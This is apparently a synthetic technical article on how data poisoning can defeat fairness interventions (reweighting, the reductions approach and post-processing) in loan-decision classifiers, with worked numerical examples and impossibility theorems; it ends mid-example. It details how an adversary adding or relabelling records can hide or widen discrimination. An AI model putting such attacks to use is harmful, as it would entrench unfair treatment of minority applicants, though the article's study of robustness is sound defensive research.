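# Robustness of Fairness Interventions to Adversarial Manipulation

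## Fairness interventions and the adversary they face

A fairness intervention, or debiasing method, is any change to a machine-learning model's training data, training procedure or outputs that aims to reduce differences in how the model treats groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Nearly all interventions use a data set to measure how often the model accepts members of each group or makes errors about them, then adjust the data, training or outputs until these rates match. An outsider who controls part of the data set can therefore influence the measured rates. Adding or altering training records to change the resulting model is called data poisoning, and research on its effects on fairness interventions dates from about 2020.

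Suppose a lender trains a model to decide on loan applications, using the records of 1,000 past borrowers and whether each one repaid. The lender imposes a fairness constraint: among people who repay, the model must approve minority and majority applicants at equal rates. But some of the records come from outside the lender. Brokers choose which files to pass on, and a partner company's staff decided which late payers to record as defaulters. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) address this kind of setting in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that an attacker may be unable to invent loan applications but may well be inside a system that picks the samples or produces the labels. If the trained model meets the constraint exactly on the lender's records, it remains an open question whether it will also do so for next year's applicants.

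### What the constraint measures

A is the protected attribute (0 for the minority, 1 for the majority), Y is the true label (1 if the borrower repaid), and Ŷ is the model's decision (1 for approval). The table shows how a model the lender trained without any constraint would treat the 1,000 borrowers. Each row is a cell, meaning the records that share a group and a true label.

| Cell | Borrowers | Model approves |
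| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, repaid | 500 | 400 |
| Majority, defaulted | 300 | 60 |
| Minority, repaid | 80 | 48 |
| Minority, defaulted | 120 | 12 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The model approves 460 of 800 majority borrowers (0.575) and 60 of 200 minority borrowers (0.30). The fairness gap, the absolute difference between the two rates, is 0.275. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to requiring equal approval rates. First, a lender can meet the requirement while choosing minority applicants carelessly, which can happen without ill will when training data on the minority is scarce. Second, the requirement rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. Here 62.5% of the majority and 40% of the minority repaid, so a lender that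 predicted repayment perfectly would still have a gap of 0.225.

Their alternatives take the true label into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who pay back their loans have the same chance of getting one:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In the table, the rates are 48/80 = 0.60 and 400/500 = 0.80, a gap of 0.20. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for the false positive rates (Y = 0), which are 12/120 = 0.10 and 60/300 = 0.20, a gap of 0.10. Chang and colleagues summarize equalized odds as the larger of the two gaps, here 0.20.

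Some papers compute the gap differently, which matters when comparing results. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) compares each group's true positive rate with the overall rate, which changes the gap from 0.20 to 0.17. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) divides the lower rate by the higher, so a score of 1 means the rates are equal, and the table's true positive rates score 0.75.

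Calibration by group concerns scores instead of decisions. If R is the model's estimated probability of repayment, then for every score r and each group a:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

Suppose the model gave everyone it approved a score of 0.80. Of the 60 minority borrowers with that score, 48 repaid, or 0.80. Of the 460 majority borrowers, 400 repaid, or 0.87, so the score is right for the minority group and 0.07 too low for the majority group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups generally conflicts with balanced errors. A calibrated score can have the same average in both groups, among those who repay and also among those who default, only if prediction is perfect or the groups repay at the same rate. This conflict was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores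 criminal defendants for their risk of re-arrest. Critics pointed to unequal errors for Black and white defendants, and defenders pointed to calibration. Imposing a fairness constraint therefore means choosing among conflicting definitions of fairness, and the choice also determines which counts an adversary has to change.

### Where interventions act

Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting or resampling records so that the groups look more alike. In-processing changes the training itself, often by adding a penalty for the fairness gap to the training loss. It also includes the reductions approach, which solves a sequence of cost-weighted classification problems. Post-processing changes the trained model's decisions by group, typically through separate score thresholds, without changing the model itself. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning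 Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 212 use in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one.

Post-processing can be vulnerable to poisoning even though it plays no part in training. The method of Hardt and colleagues needs the joint distribution of score, protected attribute and true label, or an estimate of it from a sample. If the sample comes from the same brokers, the lender is exposed in the same way.

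### What the adversary can do

The weakest adversary controls only which records are sampled. In one of Chang and colleagues' attacks, every poisoned record is genuine, with its features and label intact. A stronger version also lets the adversary flip labels. Celis and colleagues give the adversary control of the protected attributes, because people may misreport them strategically and organisations make errors when they impute missing ones. Jo and colleagues allow changes to labels and protected attributes but not to features, while Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, let the adversary rewrite the entire record. An adversary can also control a whole source, such as all the data from one broker. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. A participant can send an arbitrary update,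 and the server has no records to inspect.

The corruption rate α is the share of all training records that the adversary controls. Many experiments report the ratio ε of poisoned to clean records instead. Chang and colleagues do, and so do Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*. The conversion is α = ε/(1 + ε), so ε = 0.10 means α = 0.091. (The symbols are treacherous. Konstantinov and Lampert write η for α/(1 − α), which is ε again, whereas Celis and colleagues write η for the share itself.)

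Suppose a broker adds 80 records to the lender's 1,000, so that ε = 0.08 and α = 0.074. All 80 are minority borrowers who repaid and whom the model in the table approves. The minority's measured true positive rate rises from 48/80 (0.60) to 128/160 (0.80), which closes the equal-opportunity gap on the training data. The unchanged model classifies the new records correctly, so they add no errors, and it now satisfies the constraint. If the original 1,000 borrowers resemble future applicants, minority applicants who would repay still have a 0.60 chance of a loan, compared with 0.80 for majority applicants who would repay. All 80 records could be genuine, because a broker with enough files could find that many borrowers who fit.

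Fairness interventions are most vulnerable to manipulation when a group is small. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) shows that corrupting a fraction α of the records can move a group's measured approval rate by at most α/((1 − α)r + α), where r is the group's share of the population. At α = 0.074, this bound is 0.09 for a group that makes up 80% of the population and 0.29 for one that makes up 20%. For a group that makes up only 2%, corrupting one record in a hundred can move the rate by up to 0.34.

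Researchers assume an adversary who knows a great deal. In Chang and colleagues' work, the adversary sees the clean training data and knows the type of model, the training settings and the fairness constraint. Konstantinov and Lampert's adversary also knows the population the data are drawn from and has unlimited computing power, while the training procedure gets only the corrupted data. They justify assuming the worst case by arguing that a system that withstands this adversary withstands every weaker one. However, an attack that succeeds with full knowledge may fail for a broker who has to guess how the lender trains its models.

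Adversaries also differ in their aims. The simplest aim is to lower accuracy, which was the stated objective of Chang and colleagues' attacks, though the attacks also widened the fairness gap. An adversary may instead want to widen the gap for its own sake, preferably without changing accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this last case more troubling in practice, because accuracy does not reveal the attack and a lender that does not record protected attributes when it makes decisions cannot compare outcomes across groups. Chan and Tong study the same aim, but they attack models without any intervention because many deployed models have none, so their results bear only indirectly on whether an intervention withstands attack. Jo and colleagues' adversary wants the learner to return a particular model. If that is the model the lender would have trained without a fairness constraint, a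 successful attack leaves the intervention with no effect.

### Random records and chosen records

It also matters who picks the records the adversary rewrites. Under malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, they are picked at random. In Konstantinov and Lampert's version, each record in a clean random sample from the population is marked with probability α, independently of the others. The adversary rewrites the marked records arbitrarily and leaves the rest untouched, and the learner receives the result without the marks. The stronger variant, nasty noise, lets the adversary inspect the whole clean sample before choosing which records to rewrite.

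The table's smallest cell contains the 80 minority borrowers who repaid. At α = 0.08, an adversary who chooses which records to corrupt can rewrite all 80, leaving the learner with no examples of creditworthy minority borrowers. Malicious noise at the same rate selects records at random, so on average the adversary can rewrite only six or seven of the 80. The adversary can still add many false records to the cell but cannot remove all the true ones.

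An adversary who can choose which records to corrupt also needs fewer of them. Jo and colleagues study such an adversary and derive the smallest share of the data it must flip to make a fair learner return the unconstrained model. Their formula gives 0.018 for the table. The counts agree, provided the model does not take the protected attribute as an input. If 18 of the 32 rejected minority repayers are recorded as majority members, the true positive rates become 48/62 and 400/518, both about 0.77. The broker had to add 80 records for roughly the same effect.

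How much the distinction between malicious and nasty noise matters depends on the setting. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that impossibility results for malicious noise also hold for nasty noise, but guarantees do not automatically carry over. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms that run in reasonable time for ordinary learning, with no fairness constraint. They proved that the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent for algorithms that must work on any population. When an algorithm needs to work on only one known population, however, the tolerable rate of nasty noise can be smaller than that of malicious noise by an arbitrarily large factor, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

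Both adversaries differ from accidental noise. Blanc and colleagues note that in the standard model of such noise, each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half, and many efficient algorithms can still reach arbitrarily high accuracy. Several earlier methods for fair learning with unreliable protected attributes assume roughly this kind of random error. Celis and colleagues show that when an adversary chooses the errors, these methods can violate the fairness constraint by a large amount or lose much of their accuracy.

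Historical bias is different again, because nobody placed the errors with the fairness constraint in mind. If loan officers spent years recording minority borrowers' late payments as defaults while overlooking the majority's, the errors are systematic and may affect far more than a small share of the records. Blum and Stangl found earlier that, under some assumptions about such bias, a fairness constraint even helps the learner recover from it. Blum and colleagues contrast that finding with their own worst case. They also offer malicious noise as a way to cover unknown natural faults in the data. This is reasonable as a safety margin, up to the rate α, but it probably greatly overstates the harm that sloppy record-keeping will do to a model.

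### The training data and the population

Because of the broker's 80 records, a small fairness gap on the training data does not guarantee a small gap among the people the model will be used on. The two gaps can also differ without an adversary. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained models on COMPAS data with gender as the protected attribute, once in the standard way and with three different fairness penalties. In all four cases, the gap was larger on test data than on training data, most noticeably when training data were scarce. Some penalties narrowed this discrepancy slightly, while others widened it, in certain cases doubling it.

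Their bound on the discrepancy shrinks as the data set grows and, for a given amount of data, is tightest when the groups are equal in size. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a related condition for demographic parity. The gap carries over from the training data to the population if the model's dependence on the particular sample is limited and neither group's share of the population approaches zero.

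More data fixes that kind of failure but not poisoning. If the broker keeps supplying 80 records for every 1,000 clean ones, a lender with ten million records will estimate a gap of zero more precisely, but the estimate will be just as wrong. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, models that met the constraint on poisoned training data could discriminate more on clean test data than models with no constraint.

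Theorists differ over which of the two gaps a robust learner has to control, and the difference is easy to miss because their notation is similar. Konstantinov and Lampert and Celis and colleagues judge the learner by its gap in the true population. Blum and colleagues measure accuracy in the true population, but their definition of robustness requires equal treatment only on the corrupted data. A learner that was given the lender's 1,080 records and returned the model from the table would satisfy that fairness requirement for equal opportunity, even though the model still has a gap of 0.20 among all applicants.

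## How corrupted data changes what reductions and post-processing compute

The reductions approach and post-processing both correct a model using the number of records in each cell and the number of those records the model accepts. Reweighting needs only the cell sizes. An adversary who can shift these counts can steer the correction without changing the algorithm.

This example uses a constructed data set of 10,000 loan records in which qualified minority borrowers are rare. A model trained without any constraint treats them as follows.

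| Cell | Records | Model accepts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, qualified | 4,000 | 3,200 | 0.80 |
| Majority, unqualified | 5,600 | 560 | 0.10 |
| Minority, qualified | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Minority, unqualified | 300 | 30 | 0.10 |

The false positive rates are equal, so the unfairness under equalized odds comes entirely from the true positive rates, which differ by 0.20. Suppose an adversary adds 100 minority records, all labelled qualified, so α = 100/10,100 ≈ 0.0099. If the model accepts all 100, the minority's measured true positive rate becomes 160/200 = 0.80 and the measured gap vanishes. If the model rejects all 100, the measured rate becomes 60/200 = 0.30 and the measured gap grows to 0.50. In both cases, the model still accepts 60% of the real qualified minority applicants, provided the original 10,000 records resemble the population.

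### How far a measured rate can move

Blum and colleagues bound the shift in a true positive rate with the same formula they use for approval rates, except that r now stands for the cell's share of the clean data instead of the whole group's share. The derivation is short. Let t be the cell's acceptance rate on clean data. Malicious noise strikes records at random, so the surviving clean members of the cell make up (1 − α)r of the corrupted data. Suppose the adversary's records in this cell make up a share b of the data, and those among them that the model accepts make up a share e. The measured rate is then

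((1 − α)rt + e) / ((1 − α)r + b)

Subtracting t gives the shift:

(e − bt) / ((1 − α)r + b)

Since e lies between 0 and b, the numerator lies between −bt and b(1 − t), and its size is at most b. The fraction b/((1 − α)r + b) grows with b, which cannot exceed α. Therefore

|shift| ≤ α / ((1 − α)r + α)

(The proof in the paper's appendix writes the group's share where it needs the cell's. The stated result has it right.)

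At α = 1%, the bound is about 0.02 for a cell with half the data and 0.09 for a cell with a tenth. In the example, r is 0.01 and the bound is 0.50. The numerator implies tighter limits: an upward shift is at most (1 − t) times the bound, and a downward shift is at most t times the bound. With t = 0.60, the limits are 0.20 up and 0.30 down. Both attacks in the example reach these limits, so they are as strong as possible with 100 added records.

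Conditioning on the true label makes the minority's measured rate easier to corrupt here. Only a quarter of the group is qualified, so the same 100 records can lower its true positive rate by 0.30. They could move its approval rate, which demographic parity compares, by at most 0.20, because that rate is computed over the whole minority, which makes up 4% of the records.

The derivation holds for one fixed model and ignores sampling error. A training algorithm compares many classifiers on the corrupted data, and might select one whose rates the adversary has changed greatly. Konstantinov and Lampert cover this case with a lemma that applies to all classifiers at once. For α = 1%, a minority of 10% and at least about 4,900 records, the lemma implies that, with 95% probability, corruption moves the two groups' approval rates by less than 0.46 in total, compared with the rates on the uncorrupted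 part of the data. The constants are loose, and for a minority of 2% the limit exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

### Inside the reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, replace training under a constraint with repeated training under changing weights. For equalized odds, they require each cell's acceptance rate to match the rate for everyone with the same label, within a small slack c:

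−c ≤ P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y) ≤ c

Here h is the classifier and X is the applicant's features. Two groups and two labels give four differences, and bounding each one above and below gives eight inequalities. In the example, the true positive rate for all qualified borrowers is 3,260/4,100 = 0.795, so the difference is −0.195 for the minority and +0.005 for the majority.

These conditions are linear in the rates, which matters because the algorithm returns a random mixture Q of classifiers. A mixture's acceptance rates are weighted averages of its members' rates, so the conditions are linear in the mixing weights too. (Calibration does not fit this form, because it conditions on the model's own output.)

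The next step folds the conditions into the objective. Each inequality k gets a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0, which sets a price on violating it:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (differenceₖ − c)

The difference enters with a plus sign for the upper limit and a minus sign for the lower one. The algorithm looks for a mixture that minimises L against the multipliers that maximise it, with the multipliers' sum capped at a constant B. It keeps a running score θₖ for each inequality, starting at zero, and repeats three steps:

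1. Set each multiplier to λₖ = B·exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
2. Train the classifier that minimises L at these multipliers.
3. Measure that classifier's rates on the training data, and add η(differenceₖ − c) to each θₖ, where η is a step size.

If the latest classifier violates an inequality, the next round therefore penalizes that violation more heavily. The loop stops once neither a different mixture of classifiers nor different multipliers could improve on the averages so far by more than a chosen tolerance. For each decision, the final model uses one of the trained classifiers, drawn at random.

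Step 2 is ordinary classification with a cost on each record. Rejecting a qualified borrower costs 1 and rejecting an unqualified one costs nothing. Accepting costs 1 if the borrower is unqualified, plus this adjustment:

λ(a,y)/p(a,y) − [λ(0,y) + λ(1,y)]/p(y)

Here p(a,y) is the cell's share of the data, p(y) is the share of all records with that label, and λ(a,y) is the cell's upper-limit multiplier minus its lower-limit one. The minority's true positive rate is too low in the example, so λ for its qualified cell turns negative. Suppose it reaches −0.01 while the majority's stays at zero. The adjustment for a qualified minority borrower is −0.01/0.01 + 0.01/0.41, or about −0.98. The penalty for wrongly rejecting that borrower, relative to accepting, is now 1.98, compared with 0.98 for a qualified majority borrower. Individual records in a small cell have this much influence because λ is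 divided by the cell's share.

Now add the 100 minority records that the model accepts. All the multipliers start out equal, so the upper and lower ones cancel and round one is plain training. If the unconstrained model made the fewest errors on the clean records, it still does on the corrupted ones, because it gets all 100 additions right and no rival can do better on them. Every difference now measures zero. The running scores all fall by the same amount, the multipliers cancel again, and the next round trains the same model. The algorithm returns the unconstrained model with a measured gap of zero. (Real learners such as logistic regression minimise a smooth loss instead of counting errors, so the added records would shift the model somewhat and the result would hold only approximately.)

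If the model rejects the 100 added records, the minority's difference goes from −0.195 to −0.476, and the running score for the violated inequality rises more than twice as fast. The algorithm tries to close the gap by adding weight to the whole cell, including the adversary's false records, which make up half of it. A given multiplier adds less weight per record than before, about 0.48 instead of 0.98, since the cell appears twice as large. This offers little protection because the multiplier keeps rising, up to the cap, while the violation lasts.

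### The linear program behind post-processing

When the model outputs only accept or reject, Hardt and colleagues choose two probabilities for each group: u, the probability of accepting someone the model accepts, and v, the probability of accepting someone it rejects. This changes the acceptance rate in each cell (a combination of group and true label) from t to ut + v(1 − t). Both the error rate and the equalized-odds conditions are linear in the four probabilities, so a small linear program finds the best choice. Its coefficients come from eight counts, the number accepted and the number rejected in each of the four cells.

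On the clean example, the program cannot raise the minority's true positive rate to 0.80 without also raising its false positive rate. It lowers the majority's true positive rate instead, by accepting about 74% of the majority borrowers the model accepts and 3% of those the model rejects. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and errors rise from 1,430 to 2,230. Hardt and colleagues consider this kind of loss of accuracy an advantage, because it falls on the lender, who can recover the accuracy by predicting better for the minority.

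Equal opportunity drops the condition on false positives, which allows a solution with fewer errors. The program accepts half of the minority borrowers whom the model rejects. This equalizes the true positive rates at 0.80, with 1,545 total errors, but it also approves 165 of the 300 unqualified minority borrowers.

The table shows what the program does after each attack, assuming the corruption reaches only the sample used for post-processing. The last two columns give the true positive rates among real applicants.

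| Records added | Constraint | What the program changes | Minority | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Equal opportunity | Accepts 50% of rejected minority borrowers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| None | Equalized odds | Lowers the majority's rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 accepted | Either | Nothing | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 100 rejected | Equal opportunity | Accepts 71% of rejected minority borrowers | 0.89 | 0.80 |
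| 100 rejected | Equalized odds | Lowers the majority's rate much further | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With the accepted records, the program detects nothing to correct, and the real gap stays at 0.20. With the rejected ones, it overcorrects. Under equal opportunity, it produces a gap of 0.09 in the minority's favour and approves about three quarters of the unqualified minority borrowers. Equalized odds does more damage. The measured minority rate is 0.30, so the program lowers the majority rate to 0.30, which leaves qualified majority applicants with half the minority's chance of a loan. It accepts 1,200 of the 4,000 qualified majority borrowers, compared with 2,400 under the clean correction. In every row, the program satisfies its constraint exactly on the corrupted sample.

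If the model outputs scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, equal opportunity needs one fixed threshold per group, while equalized odds may require choosing randomly between two thresholds within a group. The thresholds depend on how each group's true and false positive rates change as the threshold moves, and in the example the minority's true positive rates are estimated from 100 scores. Hardt and colleagues ignore sampling error because they reason that samples give very accurate estimates of the eight numbers when groups and labels are reasonably balanced. That is reasonable for the data they had in mind, but the example isn't balanced, since one cell has only 1% of the records.

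The corrections can still work on uncorrupted data. Agarwal and colleagues compared them on held-out portions of four data sets, covering income, recidivism, bar exam results and occupation. Post-processing left gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions approach did at a comparable gap.

### Reweighting before training

Reweighting gives each record a weight that makes group and label look independent. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, write it as

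w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

with all three shares taken from the training data. A qualified minority record in the example gets 0.04 × 0.41 / 0.01 = 1.64. After the adversary adds 100 such records the weight is 1.04, and the correction has all but disappeared. Whether the model accepts the added records makes no difference, since the formula contains no acceptance rates. This adversary therefore needs to know less about the model than one attacking post-processing. With 115 added records the weight drops just below 1, and reweighting starts to play down the minority's qualified members.

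Agarwal and colleagues observe that a grid search over their cost adjustments can reproduce these weights. Reweighting is in effect a single round of the reductions loop with the adjustments fixed in advance. It doesn't measure the resulting model's rates, so it can't correct an overshoot. In their comparison, reweighting often left a substantial gap even on clean data.

Reweighting can also do harm when every label is right. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 medical data sets in which a positive label meant that a patient had a condition the model should catch. In one setting, 13.5% of a minority had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority, which gives the minority's positive cases a weight of roughly 0.8. Reweighting narrowed the difference in miss rates between the groups, but about three quarters of the improvement came from missing more of the minority's cases. The minority's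 miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, while overall accuracy barely changed. An adversary who adds positive records to a group can create the same imbalance, and the formula would reduce the weight of that group's positive cases in the same way.

### What an adversary can reach

An attacker who controls some training records can influence most of the quantities these methods compute, but needs a different kind of access to set any of those quantities directly.

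| Quantity | Used by | Reached through training records | Direct access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group-by-label table (cell sizes) | All three methods | Yes, by adding, relabelling or regrouping records | Stored summary counts |
| Measured group rates | Reductions, post-processing | Yes, with records the model accepts or rejects | Evaluation results |
| Multipliers | Reductions | Indirectly, through the measured rates | The running training job |
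| Costs | Reductions | Indirectly, through multipliers and cell sizes | The input to each round's learner |
| Scores | Post-processing | Only if the same records trained the scoring model | The model, or the channel that delivers its scores |
| Group recorded at decision time | Post-processing | No | The application form or customer file |

Of these, scores and costs are the most likely to be handled by an outside party. A lender may buy its scores from a vendor, and it could also rent the learner in step 2, because the reductions approach treats that learner as a black box. If the rented service ignored the costs and returned the unconstrained model every round, the lender's own loop would keep measuring a gap of 0.20 and the multipliers would climb towards their cap, so the lender could see the failure from the training data. Anyone with the records could also detect a falsified rate or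 multiplier by recomputing it. Added records leave no such inconsistency, because every later calculation on them is correct.

Post-processing treats people differently by group, so the group recorded at decision time can change the outcome. Under the clean equal-opportunity correction above, an applicant whom the model rejects has a 50% chance of a loan if recorded as minority and no chance if recorded as majority. The reductions approach uses the protected attribute in training but does not need it to make decisions, so changing the recorded group at that stage would not change the outcome.

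### Whose population the guarantee covers

Agarwal and colleagues prove that their algorithm's fairness carries over from the training data to the population, apart from an optimisation error that more computation can shrink and a difference roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of records in the cell. The proof assumes that the records come from that population. If a share α of them comes from an adversary who always supplies the same mix, the theorem still applies, but to a population in which the adversary's records make up that share. In the example, the theorem would guarantee a gap near zero in a population where the adversary added half of all qualified minority applicants.

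The corruption also makes the constraint look better supported. The slack allows for sampling error, so it shrinks as cells gain records. Doubling the smallest cell from 100 to 200 records cuts that cell's contribution to the slack by about 29%, so the lender enforces a false rate more strictly than it would have enforced the true one.

Reductions and post-processing can therefore both satisfy their fairness constraint on the corrupted data but violate it on the people they are applied to, as Chang and colleagues found in poisoning experiments. Switching to another kind of intervention does not remove the problem, since Konstantinov and Lampert's impossibility results cover every learner that has only the corrupted data.

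## Proofs about what any fair learner can guarantee

Konstantinov and Lampert proved that, for some sets of candidate classifiers, an adversary can push every learner towards a classifier less accurate and less fair than the best one available, however much data the learner has. The extra error is of order α (at least a fixed multiple of α when α is small), and the extra demographic-parity gap is of order α/P₀, where P₀ is the minority's share of the population.

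The set of classifiers a learner may choose from is its hypothesis class. Konstantinov and Lampert's first theorem concerns malicious noise, where chance decides which records the adversary rewrites. For some finite hypothesis class, every learner faces a population and an adversary that, with probability at least one half, cause

excess error ≥ min{α/(1 − α), 2P₀P₁}

excess gap ≥ min{α/(2P₀P₁(1 − α)), 1}

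Here P₁ = 1 − P₀, and "excess" is measured on the true population, relative to the best classifier in the class. The qualifier "for some class" is necessary because other classes make fairness trivial. For example, a lender that may reject everyone can always satisfy demographic parity.

### Two populations behind one data set

The proof uses a technique that Michael Kearns and Ming Li developed for ordinary learning. It takes two populations that require different classifiers and lets the adversary make their data identical.

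In this example, α = 1% and P₀ = 0.1. A sample of 10,000 records contains 9,900 clean ones on average. Every applicant has one of four profiles, and the classifier's input is only the profile, not the group.

| Profile | Population A | Population B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,860 majority, repaid | 8,860 majority, repaid |
| 2 | 940 minority, defaulted | 940 minority, defaulted |
| 3 | 50 minority, repaid | 50 majority, defaulted |
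| 4 | 50 majority, defaulted | 50 minority, repaid |

The hypothesis class contains only two classifiers. The first accepts profiles 1 and 3, and the second accepts profiles 1 and 4. In population A, the first classifier makes no errors and approves 50 of 990 minority applicants and 8,860 of 8,910 majority applicants, a gap of 0.944. The second makes 100 errors and approves every majority applicant and no minority applicants, a gap of 1. In population B, the two classifiers' results are swapped.

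The adversary writes the remaining 100 records. In population A, it submits 50 majority members who defaulted, with profile 3, and 50 minority members who repaid, with profile 4. In population B, it swaps the profiles, so the repayers have profile 3 and the defaulters have profile 4. Either way, the lender sees 50 minority repayers and 50 majority defaulters with each profile. Since the data look the same in both populations, any learning algorithm accepts profile 3 equally often in both, so in at least one of them it picks the worse classifier at least half the time. More data would not help, because the mixture would still fit both populations.

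The excess error is 100/9,900, or about 0.010, and the excess gap is 0.056. The next table repeats the calculation for other minority shares, still with α = 1%.

| Minority's share | Gap of the better classifier | Gap of the worse classifier | Excess gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.976 | 1 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.944 | 1 | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.490 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a minority of 10%, the adversary only turns an extremely unfair classifier into a completely unfair one. The result is far more serious for very small minorities, because once the minority's share falls to about half of α, a lender that could have had a perfectly fair classifier may end up with a completely unfair one.

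### Unfairness that accuracy does not reveal

With a small change to the example, the adversary can harm fairness without reducing accuracy. Suppose everyone with profile 3 or 4 repaid, and the two populations differ only in which of these profiles belongs to the minority. The adversary submits records with the group swapped, so the learner can't tell which profile that is. Both classifiers now wrongly reject 50 people who would repay, so they are equally accurate, and no classifier in the class is more accurate. The gaps are still 0.944 and 1. Konstantinov and Lampert's third theorem proves the general result that even when the learner's accuracy is the best possible, the excess gap is still at least the smaller of α/(2P₀) and 1.

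For equal opportunity, the forced excess gap is α/(2(1 − α)P₁₀), up to a cap, where P₁₀ is the proportion of the population who are qualified members of the minority. The example behind this bound needs five profiles, and it is more troubling than the demographic parity example because the best classifier makes no errors and has no gap. Suppose 99 of the 9,900 clean records belong to qualified minority borrowers, about the same proportion as in the earlier example of 10,000 loans. The adversary uses its 100 records to make 50 of those 99 borrowers indistinguishable from unqualified majority borrowers, and the learner may reject all 50. Its true positive rate is then 0.49 for the minority and 1 for the majority. Its equalized-odds gap is at least as large as the difference between these rates.

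The version of this theorem that preserves accuracy multiplies the bound by 1 − P₁₀/P₁₁, where P₁₁ is the share of qualified majority members. If P₁₁ is 40%, the forced excess gap is still 0.49. The factor is zero when P₁₀ equals P₁₁, but Konstantinov and Lampert suspect that the factor reflects their proof technique rather than any real protection.

### How close the guarantees come

Konstantinov and Lampert also proved guarantees of the same order, so no other method can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their simplest learner minimises the measured error plus λ times the measured gap, where λ sets how much fairness counts. With enough data, its true total exceeds the best possible by at most

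3α + 2λΔ, where Δ = 2α/(P₀/3 + α)

This holds for any population, any malicious adversary and any hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility. For α = 1% and P₀ = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.03 + 0.92λ and the lower bound is 0.010 + 0.056λ. The two have the same order, but their constants on the gap, 0.92 and 0.056, differ by a factor of about 16.

A different learner limits error and gap separately, provided that one classifier in the class is best at both. It keeps every classifier whose measured error is within about 3α of the lowest and whose measured gap is within about 2Δ of the smallest, then returns any of them. The excess error is at most about 6α and the excess gap at most about 4Δ. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound on the excess gap rules nothing out for a 10% minority unless α is below about 0.5%. At α = 0.1% that bound is 0.23, compared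 with a lower bound of 0.006. The theory therefore establishes how the damage grows with α and 1/P₀ but provides little information about its size at realistic values.

The lender would also have to know α and P₀ to run this learner. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating them by having a trusted authority check a small random subset of the data. If some classifier in a finite class makes no errors, they can guarantee the same order for equal opportunity with much less data, since the number of records needed grows with 1/α instead of 1/α².

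### Randomized decisions and separate rules for each group

A lender that uses the group in its decisions escapes the four-profile example. In the corrupted data, all the minority members with profile 3 or 4 repaid and all the majority members with those profiles defaulted. Accepting only the minority members among them is right in both populations. (Jo and colleagues rule out such classifiers because using the protected attribute is disparate treatment, and Konstantinov and Lampert's classifiers do not see it either.)

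Blum and colleagues allow group-aware classifiers and also let them decide partly at random. Their randomized expansion turns each classifier h in the class into a family:

- with probability 1 − p, follow h
- otherwise, ignore the applicant's features and approve with probability q

The lender can choose p and q separately for each group. This resembles Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, except that an applicant h accepts never has a lower chance of approval than one h rejects. Blum and colleagues assume that some classifier in the original class satisfies the constraint exactly on the true population. They ask how much accuracy the learner must give up, compared with the most accurate such classifier, to satisfy the constraint on the corrupted data.

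For demographic parity, the loss is of order α. Corruption may have caused the benchmark classifier's measured approval rates to differ between groups. The learner can restore each group's measured rate by approving some rejected applicants at random, or rejecting some approved ones. A small group's rate may have shifted a lot, but correcting it affects few people. By the rate-shift bound, a group with share r needs changes to at most αr/((1 − α)r + α) of all decisions, which is below α/(1 − α) for any r. The total loss for two groups is therefore at most 2α/(1 − α), or about 0.02 at α = 1%.

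The loss from requiring calibration by group is also only of order α. For each group, the learner takes the applicants with a given score and replaces that score with their repayment rate in the corrupted data. The score moves by no more than the proportion of false records in that bin, so the average change is at most of order α. This works because calibration doesn't tie one group's scores to the other's, but the learner must be able to choose its bins after the adversary has acted.

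### Why equal opportunity costs √α

Suppose the adversary controls α = 1% of 10,000 records. The minority makes up 10% of the population, half of each group repays, and the features perfectly predict who will. The 9,900 clean records then include 495 minority repayers and 495 minority defaulters. The adversary adds 100 minority records with the same features as the defaulters but labeled "repaid". A perfect classifier rejects all 100, so its measured true positive rate is 495/595, or about 0.83, for the minority and 1 for the majority.

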